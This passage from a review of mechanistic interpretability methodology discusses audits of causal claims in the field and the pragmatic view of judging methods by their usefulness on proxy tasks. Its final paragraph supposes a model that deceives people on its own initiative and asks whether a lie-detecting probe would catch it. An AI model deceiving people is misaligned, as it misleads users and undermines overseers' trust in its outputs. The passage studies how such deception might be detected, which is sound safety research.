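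Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims, and seven models, including Opus, then classified them again. Their agreement was moderate (0.56 for the size of the gap, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). People checked 43 claims against the papers and left 84% unchanged. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models trained on the same literature is weak evidence that their classifications are correct.

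Another problem is that the top category for claims covers words such as "computes", "stores" and "performs", which describe the mechanism of a behaviour, while Pearl's third layer is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Patching a recorded prompt can show what would have happened in that case without showing that a circuit is unique, so a "one-layer gap" often means that evidence for uniqueness or completeness is missing, rather than that a counterfactual is missing. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the survey as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. The survey measures how a reader might misunderstand the wording.

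In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) report a second audit, which checked ten well-known papers for missing assumptions. They argue that papers often report a good score instead of explaining why it supports the conclusion. For example, a patching effect supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway, the circuit includes every route that matters, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers had a section setting out such assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none.

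They report the same absence in a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers appeared to treat a score as causal support without stating assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. The ten-paper audit searched the main texts, but it used a single coder and a non-random sample of papers.

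Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed. They concede that sections written to do this could become boilerplate. The demand is still modest, since it doesn't require authors to prove that their explanation is the only one possible.

### Usefulness as the test

If several explanations fit, one response is to stop asking which is correct. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable proxy tasks where success would bring an ultimate goal closer, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. A sparse autoencoder would then be judged mainly by whether it helps with something people want done, and much less by its reconstruction error or the scores of its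 feature descriptions.

Random networks and partly random autoencoders can do well on those internal scores, which is a good argument for this view. Méloux and colleagues also take the pragmatic position seriously. They note that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, one could argue that it doesn't matter whether another explanation does so too. Someone who only wants to raise the toy network's output can patch a or m without settling which algorithm the network follows.

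Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Two methods can do equally well on the proxy while relying on different properties of the model, and only one of those properties may persist when conditions change. They cite the autoencoder-based probes that failed on shifted data, and argue that analyzing what the evidence could and couldn't distinguish would have predicted this failure.

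The reply shows that transfer matters, but not that a causal explanation is always the best way to ensure it. The pragmatic view is strongest when transfer can be tested directly, as it often can be. For example, a company that filters personal information out of messages can test the filter on new messages every week and retrain it when its accuracy drops, without knowing what information its probe uses.

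Success on a proxy task is weaker evidence when the case that matters can't be tested beforehand. Suppose a probe detects lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, but the goal is to catch a model that deceives people on its own initiative. There may be no confirmed examples of the second kind of lie to test the probe on. Confidence that it will work then has to come from evidence that both kinds of lie depend on the same activations, which is a claim about the network's mechanism.
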